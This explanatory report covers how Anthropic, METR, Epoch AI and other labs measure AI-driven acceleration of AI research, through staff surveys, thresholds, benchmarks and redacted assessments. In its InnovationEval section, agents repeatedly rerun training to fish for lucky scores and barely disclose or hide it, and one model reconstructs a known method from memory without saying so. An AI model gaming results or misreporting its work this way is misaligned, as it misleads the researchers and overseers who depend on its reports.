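Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey asking 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The view that strong testing is enough assumes that testers would build the better scaffold and measure the result, but Anthropic relied on its staff's guesses about how large the improvement would be.

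Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage a vaguely specified task for a week, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and lacked taste, meaning a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. But their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity, and individual estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

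### Why METR didn't trust the survey

The lowest answer available on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that this answer is compatible with any risk between 0% and 50%, which is far too wide a range to support a rating of "very low".

Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so it would not have found out if any of the other eleven had misread the question and answered too low.

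One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR dropped this objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It recommends the original review over the updated one.

The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told in the survey that it was a main input to the decision on whether to rule out the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

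METR also doubted that staff can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical that people could estimate how much better elicitation could get from a model they had not used for long. After two weeks with a model in one harness, a researcher knows how it performs there, but predicting what it could do after three months of improvements is much harder. Even specialists get this wrong, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump in exploiting memory errors shows.

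A larger objection was that the survey focused on the wrong danger. AI systems could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence.

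METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

That was a reasonable conclusion about Opus 4.6, but a developer cannot wait for months of public use before deciding whether its own staff may use a new model. It also gets no evidence from public use for a model it never releases. METR published its reviews in May, and they did not apply to Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had in April.

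### August: a threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic replaced its threshold in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the new policy's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

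This fixes two of the faults that METR had found. The threshold covers acceleration without full automation, and Anthropic doesn't have to imagine the best possible harness. Its researchers already use the best one they have, on real work and with large budgets. Any help they get should eventually affect how fast the models improve, so the pace of progress is evidence about the setup they actually use.

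The drawback is that the evidence arrives late. If researchers adopt a much better harness in March, it may speed up their experiments that week, but the company's models won't score higher until it trains a new one. The word "expect" in the policy is meant to address this delay, but it again requires a forecast.

Anthropic's August Risk Report still put the speed-up from AI below this factor of two. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise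 as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It was also less confident in the new rating, partly because its best task tests had saturated.

The private version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

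An estimate of 1.97 cannot support an inability argument if it could be wrong by even a few per cent. In November, METR judged that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed low risk but had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because a developer sets such a threshold below the level at which it expects serious harm. However, METR's verdict came 16 weeks after the date it covered.

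### November: about twice as fast

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

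METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index made by Epoch AI. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so people can compare models over time even as individual tests saturate. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The second line was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

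Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own figures are the better guide.

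The baseline partly determines whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold. METR compared the last year with an average over 19 months, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace had been 20% faster than METR's average, a factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the proper baseline would be slower and the factor would be larger.

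The cause is also uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, although other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. The policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, though someone could call 1.8 times just under the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That week Anthropic wrote, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

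Most outsiders could not have predicted this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

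Anthropic hadn't noticed the speed-up either. In its February report it estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR's later analysis puts the start of the faster period in October 2025, four months before that report. Four months may have been too short to detect the change. If the index had gone from rising 12 points a year to rising 24, the models would be only 4 points ahead of the old trend after four months, and one unusually good model could produce a gap of that size.

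### What only the insiders have seen

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other developers. METR saw material it could not describe, including measures of intermediate progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

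METR therefore relied more on other evidence than on the index that readers can examine. METR may have a stronger case than it could publish, as Mowshowitz believes. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not settle the matter.

Anthropic has a credible reason for redacting, since a detailed account of where and how AI has sped up its research would help a competitor do the same. So the best evidence of whether a developer has crossed an AI research threshold is also the riskiest to publish. This is much less of a problem for a hacking test, because the developer can release the score without revealing how it built the model.

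Some other details affect how far readers can rely on METR's judgement. A check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities was planned, but Anthropic cancelled it before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed both facts. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

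### Two research tests with different answers

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published a month earlier, makes AI research look much harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which an agent has to invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. Epoch AI compares the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a human paper the agent has never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

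Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, Sol's achieved only 15% of the gain, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns. A researcher using either agent would have had to check everything, using up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

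By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, so implementing a known idea was also difficult for them.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), another October benchmark, gives nearly the opposite impression. It measures a model's taste, meaning how well it designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. Every model directed the same coding agent, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. On each of eight tasks, the model is compared with the best attempt by any human expert, and a model that reaches the expert's result with half the experimental computing scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored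 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

In February, Anthropic's staff named taste as something Opus 4.6 lacked. By October, one of its successors was beating experts on one measure of taste. But *TasteVal* gives the model a problem to solve, whereas InnovationEval requires a new method good enough to match a published discovery. So a model could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still rarely have an idea worth publishing.

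The trend on the same benchmark also depends on the choice of scale. The best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, when measured by the computing saved, but the same models show no acceleration when measured by their final score on the tasks. One possible reason is that people need far more computing for each extra point as they near the best known result, so a small rise in score counts as a large saving. An index like AECI also depends on such choices, which is another reason to treat METR's 1.9 as a rough figure.

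These results all fit the trend METR describes in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. InnovationEval is unusual because models still score low on it, but Epoch AI needs to replace the paper it uses once models have trained on that paper. Epoch AI had to deal with this problem before it had even published the first results.

### Why tasks, surveys and speed disagree

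Task tests mostly measure an AI working alone, whereas Anthropic's pace of progress comes from people and AI working together. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on coding and running experiments, two on thinking of ideas and two on checking. If AI makes the coding and experiments 20 times as fast and does nothing for the rest, the project takes 4.3 weeks. The team is 2.3 times as fast, even though the AI would fail completely if it tried the project alone. InnovationEval's 15% and METR's doubling can therefore both be right.

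A large gain on one task can also mean little for research as a whole. Tom's Hardware reports that on an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Making code run faster is a small part of research, so this result does not show that research became 52 times faster.

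Surveys, by contrast, measure how much more work people think they get done, and even a precise answer is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed a claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It took this to mean that the AI was as useful as letting every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. But someone who answered "four times" might have meant only that they now finish four times as many coding tasks.

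Speeding up people also speeds up progress by much less than the same factor. Cotra gives a simple model of this. Researchers find better algorithms, but they need computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, multiplying labour by L multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by √L. Better algorithms are then only part of what improves a model, because larger training runs improve it too. If algorithms account for a share s of normal progress, the overall speed-up is

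s × √L + (1 − s).

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which corresponds to algorithms contributing between half and two-thirds of overall progress. The results for several values of L are below.

| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
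| 4 | 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 to 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

In the February survey, the median answer was a doubling of productivity. If that was accurate, progress would have been only 20–30% faster according to the table, a difference Anthropic could easily have missed. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. For a speed-up that large, the table would give slightly more than METR's doubling.

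Exaggeration could explain the difference, but Cotra suggests it arises because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up a doubled pace takes more labour each month. She thinks labour may now need to speed up about 10 times. This is a rough calculation, and the square root is a convenient assumption that nobody has tested inside a laboratory. If computing power matters more than labour, the necessary speed-up would be more than 10 times.

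Her model does make the sources of evidence easier to compare. A survey answer of 12 and a measured pace of 1.9 are roughly consistent, but an answer of 12 and a pace of 1.1 would mean that one of them was badly wrong.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI assesses the same ability mainly with task tests, such as the 41 real research bugs it gave GPT-6 Astra. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had doubled its pace would be well short of that fivefold speedup but might have crossed Anthropic's threshold.

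The companies also treat doubt differently. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out. Under that rule, Anthropic's private statement in August that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two would have ended its inability argument.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of its AI researchers at similar cost. It gives no number for "substantially", which leaves more to judgement than Anthropic's factor of two. In 2025 the company used METR's RE-Bench to test its models for these levels.

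There seems to be no outside estimate of how much AI has accelerated research at either company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a related pilot assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risk from misaligned agents inside their own organisations. The assessment could be extended to the pace of research, and comparing several companies would help show whether Anthropic's acceleration is real or partly an effect of how it measures its own models.

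### What would make an assessment adequate

The survey is the easiest part to improve. METR recommends letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "less than 1%". It also recommends asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and recording how long each person had used the model. A developer could also check the answers by asking staff to predict how the model will perform on specific tasks three months later, with whatever harness exists by then. After a few rounds, the developer would know how much its staff tend to underestimate the gains from better elicitation and could widen the safety margin to match.

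Task tests need problems that the best models still fail, and the agents should have the same harness and budget as the developer's researchers. InnovationEval's agents used thousands of dollars of computing, far less than a developer can spend on its own research. Low scores with such a budget are weak evidence of what the same model could do inside the company. A developer could run the test with its internal models, its own harness and a hundred times the budget. Its researchers' unpublished discoveries also give it new problems that outsiders lack. It could keep some of these discoveries out of the training data and test whether an agent can rediscover them.

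Low scores would still not rule out an acceleration like the one METR found, since people can supply the ideas that an agent lacks. Developers therefore need to directly measure people working with AI. METR's trial comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on one fixed task is a good template. Repeating it on several stages of research would show which stages AI had sped up and which were now slowing the rest. Comparing work done with and without AI may soon be impractical, because researchers may refuse to work without it or be out of practice at doing so. Comparing each model with its predecessor avoids this problem.

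For earlier warning, METR suggests that developers track algorithmic efficiency and their spending on each input to research, since both can change before the effect appears in a new model. If efficiency began to improve twice as fast, a developer could act before training the model that would reveal the acceleration on a benchmark.

The developer should then compare the upper end of the estimate with the threshold. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 is no longer usable for an inability argument, because the range extends well above it. Getting the upper end below 2 would require either much better measurements or a slower pace. Developers should also decide before the assessment which results would end the argument. Anthropic set a limit of 0.6 on its research suite, but relied on other evidence after a model slightly exceeded it. That may have been justified, but a limit gives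 little protection if exceeding it has no consequences.

Someone outside the company also has to see the evidence. Publishing all of it could help competitors, but there are options between full publication and secrecy. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see METR's full report, which would let officials check the conclusion without revealing the details to rivals. METR wants companies to be able to redact its reviews but not to block them entirely. Anthropic still had the right to block the February review.

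Assessors have to do all this quickly enough to keep up with the models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If the company was improving its models at twice the old pace, the models improved as much in that time as they once would have in 22 weeks. OpenAI went from a model it rated below High for self-improvement to one that reached High in less than eleven weeks. Outside assessors could keep up better if they had permanent access and updated a standing estimate each month, because they would then only need to revise the latest figures for a new model or harness.
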